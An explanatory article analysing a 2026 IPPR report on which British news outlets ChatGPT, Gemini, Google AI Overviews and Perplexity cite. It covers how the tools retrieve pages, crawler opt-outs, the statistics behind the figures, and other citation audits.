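# The 2026 IPPR report on which news outlets AI tools cite

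## How AI tools choose news sources, and what IPPR set out to test

*AI's got news for you* (2026), by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung, examines how artificial intelligence is affecting the supply of news in Britain. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published the report on 30 January 2026. Powell and Jung put 100 news questions to four AI tools that answer in their own words (ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity) and counted which news outlets the answers linked to. Each tool relied heavily on a few large outlets, but which outlets these were differed between tools. ChatGPT and Gemini did not link to the BBC, Britain's most popular news source, in any of their answers. In the accompanying press release, *Revealed* (2026), IPPR called on the government to make AI companies pay for the news they use through licences that publishers negotiate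 collectively, introduce standard "nutrition labels" that show where an AI answer comes from, and fund independent news, including an AI news service led by the BBC.

A search engine gives readers a page of links to choose from, while an AI tool gives them a finished answer with a handful of links, so most of the selection happens before they see anything. In its web summary of *AI's got news for you*, IPPR described AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices". Whether these are "choices" depends on how links get into an answer, since an outlet can be left out at several stages without anyone at an AI company deciding to exclude it.

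### Training and retrieval

AI tools write their answers using a language model, which gets its general knowledge from training. Developers run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. This process doesn't record which newspaper a fact came from. Training also ends well before the public can use the model, so a model working from training alone has no information about this morning's vote in Parliament.

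To answer questions about recent events, AI tools use retrieval, which means the tool fetches web pages when somebody asks a question and the model writes its answer from them. Google also calls this grounding in its guide for website owners. A citation is a link to a source that the tool attaches to its answer. IPPR counted citations, so it tested retrieval. A newspaper whose archive was used to train a model may have shaped many answers without being cited in any of them.

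### From question to citation

The first step is deciding whether to search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also request a search. Without a search, an answer will rarely link to a news outlet. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 logged answers from spring 2025, all from models with search available. They found no recorded page visit behind 34% of the answers from Google's Gemini models, 24% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and about 2% of those from Perplexity's models.

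Those rates probably overstate the problem for news, since the sample included coding and creative writing. The kind of question matters a great deal. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, looked at 80 real requests to ChatGPT and saw search queries follow 18 of the 23 commercial ones but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. (Tannenbaum works for a firm that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, and none of the requests came from a news category.)

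Next the tool turns the question into search queries. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for something narrower. Google uses the term "query fan-out" for sending several related queries at once. The rewording can change which sources the search finds. For example, a question about a political row over migration might become a search for migration statistics, which favours government websites over newspapers. ChatGPT can also use the user's approximate location and saved memories when it writes queries, so IPPR had good reason to switch off all personalisation.

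A search engine then returns a ranked list of pages from its index, the store of pages it has already collected. Pages outside the index cannot appear in the list, and pages far down the list may never reach the model. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) built a search agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and gave it 130 everyday questions, of which it completed 129. Each search returned five pages. The agent typically found 12 different pages per question and cited six. It cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place.

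Selvam and Ghosh tested whether a page's search rank affects its chance of being cited. They took pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped their order and regenerated the answer with everything else unchanged. Moving a page above the other raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main run, but did not raise it in a second set of cases. Most of the citation gap between higher- and lower-ranked pages therefore probably reflects search engines putting the more useful pages first.

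The model now has the text of several pages and uses only some of the passages. About three quarters of the pages that Selvam and Ghosh reviewed contained a passage supporting one of the facts the answer needed, so many usable pages go uncited. When they rewrote a page with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, it received an average of half a citation more per answer, though they could not establish that it was more likely to be cited at all. Chance also plays a part. When they regenerated answers from identical material, 15% of the outcomes changed between cited and not cited.

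Finally, an AI tool can draw on a page without linking to it. In the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, Perplexity's models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited a median of five. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found no cited website in 38% of Gemini responses. Such figures depend heavily on the version and the set-up. Strauss and colleagues used the models' developer interface, not the consumer apps that IPPR was interested in.

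A link does not guarantee that the reader learns the outlet's name. *Audit des nouvelles par l'IA* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a Canadian audit, found that 52% of responses included at least one Canadian link, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

Leaving aside the odd link that a model produces without searching, the steps multiply:

share of answers citing an outlet = (share of questions that trigger a search) × (share of those searches in which the outlet's pages reach the model) × (share of those cases in which the answer cites it)

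Suppose a tool searches for 90% of questions. If an outlet's pages reach the model in half of those searches, and the tool cites the outlet in 60% of those cases, the outlet appears in 27% of answers. An outlet whose pages reach the model in 90% of searches, but which the tool cites in only a third of those cases, also appears in 27%. IPPR measured this final share of answers, so a middling score cannot show at which stage an outlet lost out. A score of exactly zero for a very large outlet is more informative, because a block on the tool's access could exclude the outlet every time, while ranking and chance would be unlikely to.

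### Crawlers and robots.txt

Blocks apply to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. A website states which crawlers may collect its pages in a public file called robots.txt. For example, the line `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /` tells GPTBot not to collect any of the site's pages. Compliance is voluntary because the file cannot enforce these rules.

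One company may run several crawlers for different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather text for training and OAI-SearchBot to gather pages for ChatGPT's search. A publisher can block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot, which keeps its pages out of future training but lets them appear in answers. A site that blocks OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a bare navigational link. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, visits pages in response to users' requests, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits. IPPR collected its answers in October and November 2025, before that warning appeared. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI removed its wording about ChatGPT-User obeying robots.txt on 9 December 2025.

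Google's arrangement is different, and it matters for reading IPPR's results. Its ordinary crawler, Googlebot, supplies both Google Search and AI Overviews, while a separate robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, covers Gemini. Google told a parliamentary committee that it does not use a site's pages for grounding in Gemini if the site has set Google-Extended, and that the setting does not affect the site's place in Search. A British publisher in autumn 2025 could thus opt out of Gemini and keep its place in Search, but it had no comparable way to opt out of AI Overviews. The only options in an older version of Google's guidance, *AI features and your website*, were to limit how much of a page Search could show or to remove the page from Search. In June 2026, Google began testing a separate opt-out with some British sites, as it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website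 owners*.

### The four products

ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity are separate assistants that people choose to open and type questions into. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary results of a Google search, whether or not the user wanted one. Users cannot turn the feature off, though they can filter a search to show only web links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. By Google's count, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026.

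The tools also get their pages from different places. ChatGPT relies on outside search companies and on material that partner publishers supply directly. At its launch, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* listed Reuters and the Financial Times among the publishers it had worked with, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a search engine that ChatGPT queries for work and education accounts. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands led by BBC* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Perplexity uses both its own crawler, PerplexityBot, and crawlers that other companies run.

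| AI tool | Where its pages come from | How a site could refuse in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Outside search providers, OpenAI's search crawler, partner publishers | Refuse OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt |
| Gemini (Google) | Google Search | Set Google-Extended in robots.txt |
| Google AI Overviews | Google's Search index | No separate opt-out; only limits on snippets, or leaving Search |
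| Perplexity | Its own crawler and outside crawlers | Refuse PerplexityBot in robots.txt; outside crawlers complicate this |

Two tools from the same company can cite largely different pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and a Gemini model on 11,500 queries in December 2025, a few weeks after IPPR's test. It measured overlap as the number of pages two lists share, divided by the number of different pages across both lists. AI Overviews and Gemini scored 0.11 on average, or roughly two shared pages when each cites nine or ten sources. AI Overviews and the ordinary results beneath them scored 0.18. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) also found that almost 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. AI Overviews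 may depend on Google's index, but they do not simply summarise its top results.

AI Overviews do not appear for every search. Google has said that it does not show them on news queries, but ADM+S, an Australian research centre, analysed more than 17,000 search results on political subjects and found that claim too simple. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 13.7% of trending American searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. IPPR got one for 61 of its 100 queries, so its figures for AI Overviews are based on fewer answers than its figures for the other three tools.

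### IPPR and the British news outlets

IPPR is a charity that journalists usually place left of centre, as Tech Defused's *AI news should carry nutrition labels, UK thinktank urges* did. It advertises its close links to the Labour Party, which has been in government since 2024. In the press release for the report, IPPR mentioned alumni in Downing Street, the cabinet and parliament, and took credit for ideas behind several of the government's main policies. It named no funder for the report in the release, but included a supporting statement from the head of the News Media Association, a trade body for newspaper publishers whose members would gain from the payments IPPR proposes.

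Powell is a senior research fellow at IPPR, and Jung is its associate director for economic policy and AI. Both had views on the subject before this report. Powell co-wrote a July 2025 policy brief, Böswald, Powell and Calnan's *From Crisis to Renewal*, which described AI Overviews as "the new front door to news" and proposed using competition policy to counter their effects. Jung has argued that governments should steer AI towards social benefit and not merely speed it up. That history is more a reason to examine how the report gets from its findings to its demands than to distrust its count of links. The report also makes a case for using AI in news. *Could AI be a 'force for good' in local news?*, by the charity Public Interest News Foundation, highlights its argument that AI could turn articles into audio, answer readers' follow-up questions and reach people who do not speak English.

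Nine news organisations recur in the results. The BBC is a public broadcaster funded mostly by a household licence fee, and its charter requires impartiality. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports survey data from the media regulator Ofcom showing that the BBC still dominates British news use. The Guardian is centre-left and belongs to the Scott Trust, which exists to protect its independence. Reuters, an international news agency, is part of the Canadian company Thomson Reuters and is formally committed to freedom from bias. The Independent is an online-only title with liberal leanings, and Evgeny Lebedev is one of its main shareholders. The Financial Times, owned by the Japanese group Nikkei, is a business paper that is broadly centrist and favours open markets. The other four lean right, though The Sun backed Labour at the 2024 election. The Telegraph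 is the traditional paper of Conservative readers and was going through a drawn-out sale when IPPR ran its test. Lord Rothermere's company DMGT owns the Daily Mail, and Rupert Murdoch's family has long controlled The Sun through News Corp. GB News is a television channel and website that began in 2021, and its main backers are the investment firm Legatum and the hedge fund manager Paul Marshall.

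## The IPPR test: 100 news questions put to four AI tools

Powell and Jung had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, generate 100 questions about British news, rather than writing the questions themselves or collecting them from real users. The subjects ranged from politics and current affairs to celebrities, entertainment and sport, according to Tobitt, who covered the research for the trade publication Press Gazette. Anthropic makes none of the four tools, so no tool was tested with questions from its own maker's model.

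The researchers put the questions to the tools in October and November 2025, with personalisation switched off, and ran each question once. Böswald, Powell and colleagues later described the test as a "small-scale one-shot experiment". Google showed an AI Overview for 61 of the questions. If the other three tools answered all 100, the test produced 361 answers, with roughly 2,500 links in total, or about seven per answer.

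Powell and Jung counted only the links in the running text of an answer. They ignored lists of links at the bottom because a tool may add pages there that it did not use in writing the answer. This rule is sensible, but it makes a tool that puts many of its sources only in a list at the end appear to rely on fewer outlets than it did. They counted a repeated link once, and presumably counted links to two different Guardian articles as two.

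Journalism made up 40% of the sources, government websites 23%, and everything else 37%. Even on questions about the news, most links led somewhere other than a news outlet. The "share of news links" figures below cover only the links to journalism.

### Results for each tool

IPPR gave the share of answers citing particular outlets in its press release, and Tobitt reported each top outlet's share of news links.

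| AI tool | Answers | Top outlet | Share of answers citing it | Its share of news links | Share of answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100 | The Guardian | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | 100 | The Guardian | 53% | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61 | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | 100 | BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |

After the Guardian, ChatGPT most often cited Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times, in that order. It cited the Telegraph in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, The Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

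The Guardian was the top news source on the two AI tools that never cited the BBC, which was itself the top source on the other two.

The percentages in the AI Overviews row leave out the 39 questions for which Google showed no overview, so the BBC's 52.5% is 32 answers out of 61. AI Overviews cited the BBC at a higher rate than Perplexity when they appeared, but across all 100 questions Perplexity cited it 36 times and AI Overviews 32 times. The 61 questions may also differ in kind from the other 39. Perplexity's 36 BBC answers could all be among the 61, which would make its rate on those questions 59%, or they could mostly be among the other 39. A fair comparison of the two tools would use the same 61 questions for both.

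### How 58% and 27% can both describe the Guardian

Share of answers is the percentage of ChatGPT's 100 answers that contained at least one Guardian link. Share of news links is the percentage of all links to news outlets in those answers that went to the Guardian. An answer with one link each to the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent counts as one Guardian answer on the first measure and adds one Guardian link out of three to the second.

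Suppose ChatGPT's 100 answers contained 300 news links, and 81 of those links, spread over 58 answers, went to the Guardian. The Guardian would appear in 58% of answers and receive 27% of news links. The gap between the two figures grows as each answer cites more outlets. If a tool cited ten outlets once each in every answer, always including the Guardian, the Guardian would appear in 100% of answers and receive 10% of links.

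A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that a tool citing its most-cited outlet often linked to more than one of that outlet's articles. If 40% of about 2,500 links went to journalism, the four tools made about 1,000 news links. The top outlet on each tool received between 27% and 41% of that tool's news links, so together the top outlets received about 270 to 410. Those links appeared in 179 answers (58 + 53 + 32 + 36), or roughly 1.5 to 2.3 links per answer.

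IPPR's headline figure for concentration is 34%, which is the plain average of the four top shares:

(27 + 37 + 41 + 31) / 4 = 34

This 34% is an average of two Guardian figures and two BBC figures, but IPPR's list of key findings attributes it to "the single most-cited news source", which suggests that it belongs to one outlet. No outlet averaged 34% across the four tools when weighted equally, because none came top on all of them. The BBC's own average, including its zeros on two tools, is 18%. The calculation also gives AI Overviews the same weight as the other tools, although they produced fewer answers. Excluding them only lowers the average to about 32%.

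The top outlet's share of all links is smaller still. If journalism made up 40% of each tool's links, an outlet with 34% of the news links would have about 14% of all links.

### How far chance could have moved the figures

Another 100 questions from the same source would have given somewhat different percentages. A 95% confidence interval expresses how different. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value 95% of the time. The true value here is the share that a tool would show over an endless supply of similar questions. For small samples and rare events a good choice is the Wilson interval:

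(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. When an outlet has no citations at all, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which for 100 answers is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. Applied to IPPR's counts, the method gives these ranges:

| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian on ChatGPT | 58 of 100 | 48.2% to 67.2% |
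| Guardian on Gemini | 53 of 100 | 43.3% to 62.5% |
| BBC on AI Overviews | 32 of 61 | 40.2% to 64.5% |
| BBC on Perplexity | 36 of 100 | 27.3% to 45.8% |
| Telegraph on ChatGPT | 4 of 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| GB News on ChatGPT | 3 of 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| The Sun on ChatGPT | 1 of 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| BBC or Daily Mail on ChatGPT | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |

The largest differences between the tools are very unlikely to be due to chance. If ChatGPT cited the BBC in 5% of answers to questions like these, the probability of seeing no BBC citations in 100 answers would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. A true rate anywhere near Perplexity's 36% can be ruled out. However, the five-point difference between the Guardian's scores on ChatGPT and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

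The same method would understate the uncertainty in the shares of news links, because it assumes that observations are independent, and links in the same answer are not. An answer with three Guardian links is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The share of answers is therefore the statistically safer measure, even though IPPR based its 34% on links.

Ranking two outlets on the same tool calls for a different calculation, because both had the same 100 chances. The sign test sets aside the answers that cite both outlets or neither, since these do not favour either one. It then asks how often a fair coin would split the remaining answers as unevenly as the tool did. For GB News and the BBC on ChatGPT, three answers remain and all three went to GB News. The chance that three tosses all fall the same way, heads or tails, is

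2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

Researchers usually want this number below 0.05 before they call a difference established. GB News's three answers to the BBC's none give a number well above that, and the Telegraph's four to none still gives 0.125. GB News would have needed six to none, which gives 0.03. If the true rates were 3% and zero, a test with 300 questions would have had almost a nine in ten chance of showing the difference.

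The Guardian's first place on ChatGPT, by contrast, is probably not due to chance. IPPR's press release gives no percentage for Reuters, the runner-up. But even in the case least favourable to the Guardian, where ChatGPT never cited both outlets in the same answer, the sign test would put the Guardian ahead of any rival cited in up to 37 answers. A higher count for a rival would be hard to reconcile with IPPR's description of the Guardian as "linked to far more than any other outlet".

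### The GB News headline

IPPR headed its press release "ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire than the BBC". The GB News comparison is based on three ChatGPT answers that cited GB News and none that cited the BBC. The release contains no figures for Al Jazeera or Marie Claire.

The headline accurately describes the 100 answers. But because ChatGPT cited the BBC in none of them, IPPR could have made the same comparison with any outlet that ChatGPT cited even once, such as The Sun, which appeared in one answer. ChatGPT didn't cite the Daily Mail either. Further down the same release, IPPR named GB News as one of the outlets that received "limited exposure" on ChatGPT.

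The count alone cannot establish that ChatGPT would keep citing GB News more than the BBC. Better evidence comes from outside the test: the BBC refuses to let ChatGPT use its pages. OpenAI confirmed in a statement to City AM, for *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respects such choices by publishers "like BBC News". So the ranking is probably right, but the BBC's absence produced it, and almost any outlet that remained available could have been in GB News's place.

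ChatGPT cited the centre-left Guardian in 58 answers, and the Telegraph, GB News, The Sun and the Daily Mail in at most eight between them. These figures contradict the impression the headline might give, by naming right-leaning GB News, that ChatGPT also leans right or at least prefers a partisan channel to an impartial one. Anyone worried about political balance has more reason to look at the Guardian's lead, but a count of links doesn't show whether the answers themselves leaned either way, since a Guardian link might support only a football score.

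Journalists who covered the research mostly led with more robust findings. City AM's headline mentioned the BBC's absence, and Tobitt's headline named the BBC and the Guardian as the leading sources. *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed*, on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, led with the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent. City AM listed the Financial Times ahead of the Independent in its account of ChatGPT's sources, while IPPR listed them in the opposite order. Neither published percentages for the two outlets, and if their scores were close, another 100 questions might have reversed the order.

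### What 100 generated questions can stand for

The intervals above account only for random variation in which 100 questions the generator produced. They would be just as narrow if the generator produced questions that nobody in Britain asks. IPPR called the queries "randomly generated", but a statistical random sample has to be drawn from a real population, such as a log of what people typed. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, a post about the results, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2026) called the queries "hypothetical" and distinguished answers obtained by prompting from data that track what real users do.

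The mix of subjects could affect the results, because a tool's overall figure for an outlet is an average over subjects, weighted by the number of questions on each. Suppose ChatGPT cites the Guardian in 70% of answers about politics and 40% of answers about sport and celebrities. The Guardian's overall score would be 58% with 60 political questions and 40 of the other kind, but 49% with 30 and 70, with no change in ChatGPT itself. Marie Claire, a women's magazine, presumably appears in the results because of questions about celebrities or fashion, so its share would rise or fall with the number of those questions.

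The phrasing of a search could matter as much as its subject. Google showed AI Overviews for 61% of IPPR's queries, close to the rate that Xu and colleagues found for searches phrased as questions, which would make sense if Claude wrote full questions. People who type two or three keywords into Google may see far fewer AI Overviews, and therefore far fewer of the BBC links in them, than IPPR did in its test.

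The questions may also have included too little breaking news. Unless Powell and Jung gave Claude current headlines, its questions would have leaned towards long-running subjects it knew from training, such as hospital waiting lists or interest rates, for which explainers and official statistics are good alternatives to news reports. Questions about something that happened an hour ago might favour news agencies and live coverage, which could raise journalism's 40% share of the sources and change which outlets make it up.

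Questions from a single model also tend to resemble one another, and ten variations on the cost of living do not carry ten questions' worth of information. Statisticians adjust for this by reducing the sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group of similar ones, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If, for illustration, IPPR's questions fell into 20 groups of five with a ρ of 0.2, the 100 questions would be worth about 56 independent ones. The interval for the Guardian on ChatGPT would widen from 48–67% to about 45–70%. Much larger groups or a much higher ρ would still leave the Guardian far ahead of the Telegraph, but would make rankings among outlets with a handful of citations even less reliable.

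Powell and Jung ran each question only once. Selvam and Ghosh found that chance affects which pages a tool cites, but the intervals already allow for this. For estimating an overall percentage, asking 100 different questions once is also better than asking 20 questions five times. However, a single run does not show how consistent the citations are for any one question. Powell and Jung could not tell whether the tools would have cited GB News again in the three cases where they did, or whether some questions reliably brought up the Guardian while others did so by chance.

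A confidence interval does not account for changes that affect every question at once, such as a new search supplier, a new licensing deal or a publisher's decision to block a crawler. IPPR lists among its findings that sourcing "can change overnight". This is plausible, because many settings feed into an answer, but a test with one run per question cannot demonstrate it. That would require putting the same questions to the same tools on different dates. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models that their tools used in autumn 2025, so the percentages describe how those products behaved then and may not apply to the tools of the same name today.

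The most serious gap in the design is the lack of ordinary search results for comparison. Powell and Jung compared the outlets the tools cited most with the most popular outlets in Britain, which shows who gains and who loses but not what AI added. To measure that, they could have typed the same 100 questions into a conventional search engine and recorded the first page of links. If the Guardian had appeared for 55 of them, ChatGPT's 58% would simply reflect what search engines return for questions like these, whereas if it had appeared for 15, ChatGPT would have multiplied its presence almost fourfold. IPPR's figures are consistent with either result. Nielsen did compare them with data on how Britons reached news online in 2017, but cautioned that the comparison was not like for like.

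The tools can be compared with each other without such a control, because all four answered the same questions. For example, Google AI Overviews cited the BBC in more than half of their answers, while Gemini, also a Google product, never cited it. A general weakness of BBC pages in Google's index therefore cannot explain why Gemini never did.

### "Narrow" and "inconsistent"

IPPR described the tools' sources as both "narrow" and "inconsistent". Each word covers several claims, and the test bears on them unequally.

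If "narrow" means that one outlet takes a large part of the news links on each tool, the evidence is good. The top outlet's share ranged from 27% to 41% across the tools. Tobitt reported that the leading outlet had on average four times as many links as the next. That average is weaker evidence, because a high ratio on one tool could account for most of it. For example, ratios of two, two, two and ten average four.

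"Narrow" might instead mean that the tools drew on few outlets altogether, but the evidence for that is weaker. On ChatGPT, 73% of news links went to outlets other than the Guardian. Al Jazeera and Marie Claire also turned up, which suggests that the tools cited a fairly large number of outlets occasionally. OpenAI told City AM that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources", which is compatible with IPPR's numbers. A tool can cite dozens of outlets over 100 answers and still send its users to one of them most of the time. Someone who asks a few questions a week will mainly see the outlet that the tool cites most.

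IPPR also warned that heavy reliance on some outlets could narrow the range of perspectives people encounter. The test did not measure that range. Powell and Jung's counts show which outlets the answers linked to, but finding out whether an answer gave one side of an argument or several would require reading it. The outlet's name is not enough, because two outlets with opposite politics may run the same agency report, and one newspaper may print columnists who disagree.

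The test's firmest result, at least for the BBC, is that sourcing differs from tool to tool. The BBC was cited in none of the answers from two tools, 36% from a third and 52.5% from the fourth, far more variation than chance would produce. For most other outlets, the press release gives figures only for ChatGPT, so readers can't use it to check whether the Telegraph, for example, did better on Perplexity.

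## Other audits of the outlets AI tools cite

IPPR's test was an audit, a study that questions a system or examines its logged answers to find out how it behaves. Other researchers have audited the news sources AI tools cite, using real people's questions, requests for the latest headlines, and questions about British towns. Most of these studies are much larger than IPPR's. A result found in studies with different designs is also less likely to be due to the particular questions one study used.

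### Questions from real users

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers to their question and can vote for the better one. The answers came from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and contained 366,087 links.

About 9% of those links went to news outlets, compared with 40% in IPPR's test, because most people were asking about other things, such as technology or entertainment. OpenAI's models linked to news more often than the other two companies' models. *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Semrush, which sells AI visibility tools, similarly found that ChatGPT cites news more than Gemini or Google's other AI products do.

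These were the five news websites that each company's models cited most, with their shares of that company's news links:

| OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Associated Press, 12.2% | Forbes, 2.5% | Yahoo, 2.7% |
| Financial Times, 7.0% | Al Jazeera, 2.5% | 163.com, 2.0% |
| Axios, 6.7% | CBS News, 2.0% | Sohu, 2.0% |
| Time, 3.9% | Associated Press, 2.0% | New York Times, 1.7% |
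| Top 20 together, 67.3% | Top 20 together, 31.9% | Top 20 together, 28.5% |

Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, received more than a third of OpenAI's news links. The BBC ranked first for Perplexity, as it did in IPPR's test, but with about a tenth of the share. The Guardian, which led on ChatGPT in IPPR's test, received only 0.6% of OpenAI's news links, compared with 0.8% for the BBC. These rankings are a poor guide to what a British reader would see because the site's users came from many countries, which also helps to explain the Indian and Chinese websites in the table.

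Yang measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every outlet receives the same number of links, and it approaches 1 if a single outlet receives nearly all of them:

G = (average difference in links between two outlets) / (2 × average links per outlet)

OpenAI's models had a Gini coefficient of 0.83, Perplexity's 0.77 and Google's 0.69. Perplexity scored higher than Google even though its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of the links, because it cited 1,430 news outlets, many only once or twice, against Google's 881. If a tool links ten times each to three outlets, its Gini is 0. If it also links once each to seven more, its Gini rises to 0.51, although each leading outlet's share falls from 33% to 27%. A high Gini can therefore come from a long tail of rarely cited outlets, which is not what people usually mean by a narrow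 range of sources. The leading outlets' share of links is a better guide to what users see. The links from OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on both measures.

Yang also compared how different models divided their news links among outlets, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for no outlets in common. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. This fits IPPR's finding that sourcing differs from tool to tool. It also suggests that much of the difference comes from something a company's models share, such as a search system, although Yang's data are not enough to identify the cause.

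### Requests for the latest news

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with a conventional news search, which IPPR's test did not do. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest online articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. They ran the same topics through Google News. All the requests were in English, with the location set to the United States.

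| System | Links per topic over the week | Different outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 70 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, returned almost as many links as Google News but took them from little more than half as many outlets. Claude also linked to significantly fewer outlets than Google News. Gemini linked to fewer too, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Adjusting for the number of links did not change these results. Only GPT-4o mini spread its links among outlets significantly less evenly than Google News did.

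The Guardian and the New York Times were less prominent in the models' lists than in Google News, although the Guardian came first in IPPR's test. Claude featured official and campaigning bodies, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch, more prominently. GPT-4o mini ranked OpenAI's partner outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. The other systems covered the same topics, so the partners' general prominence is unlikely to explain this.

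Minici and colleagues also checked how consistent the links were between runs, which IPPR could not do because it ran each question only once. They asked GPT-4o mini about ten of the topics, ten times each. The typical overlap between two runs was 0.8, roughly that of two nine-link lists with eight links in common. Telling the models that the reader was rich or poor, young or old, male or female, or left- or right-wing made no significant difference to which outlets they cited. IPPR's single run per question may therefore be less of a weakness than it looks, at least over a short period.

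However, a model asked for ten headlines about hospital waiting lists may choose different pages from one asked to explain why the lists are growing. The topics also left out sport and local news.

Another limitation is that Minici and colleagues queried the models through developer interfaces, while the public uses apps. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the two routes on questions about mental health. Government and public bodies received 26.4% of the links in the ChatGPT app, but 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini through the developer interface. For Perplexity, the two routes gave nearly identical results. Audits of OpenAI's models through the developer interface may therefore be an especially poor guide to what ChatGPT's users see.

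### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have rerun IPPR's British questions on models from 2026. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a repeat. Over two weeks in February 2026, it tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions with web search switched on. Each question came from an article published that day by one of six BBC regional services, none of them British.

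The BBC was therefore an obvious source for every answer. Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, cited it in 28.5% of answers. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2%, or about four answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. GPT-5 still got 85% of the questions right and Claude 90%, so the models could usually find the facts in other outlets, although having five options to choose from made the questions easier. IPPR's test also found no BBC citations from ChatGPT, and the study supports that finding with a newer OpenAI model, different questions and a sample 21 times as large. It offers no such support for Gemini, because the researchers could not trace Gemini's redirect links to the original pages.

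The language of a question also affected which sources AI tools cited. Suzgun and colleagues found that English Wikipedia was the most-cited website even for questions in Hindi, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined citations of state-controlled media in answers on AI Search Arena. When people asked in a country's national language, 16.7% of the links to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the gap. An audit that uses only English questions, as IPPR's presumably did, would miss such effects.

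### Local news

*AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026), published by Press Gazette, reports a test by Searchable, a firm that sells AI search visibility services. Searchable wrote 20 questions on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions, and asked them about 100 British towns and cities. It used ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode search features. The firm counted 30,000 prompts, which would fit asking each question about each place three times on each tool. The answers contained 244,725 links.

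Waugh reports that ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. The same article also reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers at a rate of 21.2% on local queries and national ones at 18.8%. The 0.9% and the 21.2% can't both be shares of the same thing. Perhaps the lower figure covers only questions about council decisions, or the higher one is a share of links to newspapers. Waugh does not explain the difference, so the 0.9% is a weak basis for claims about local news in general.

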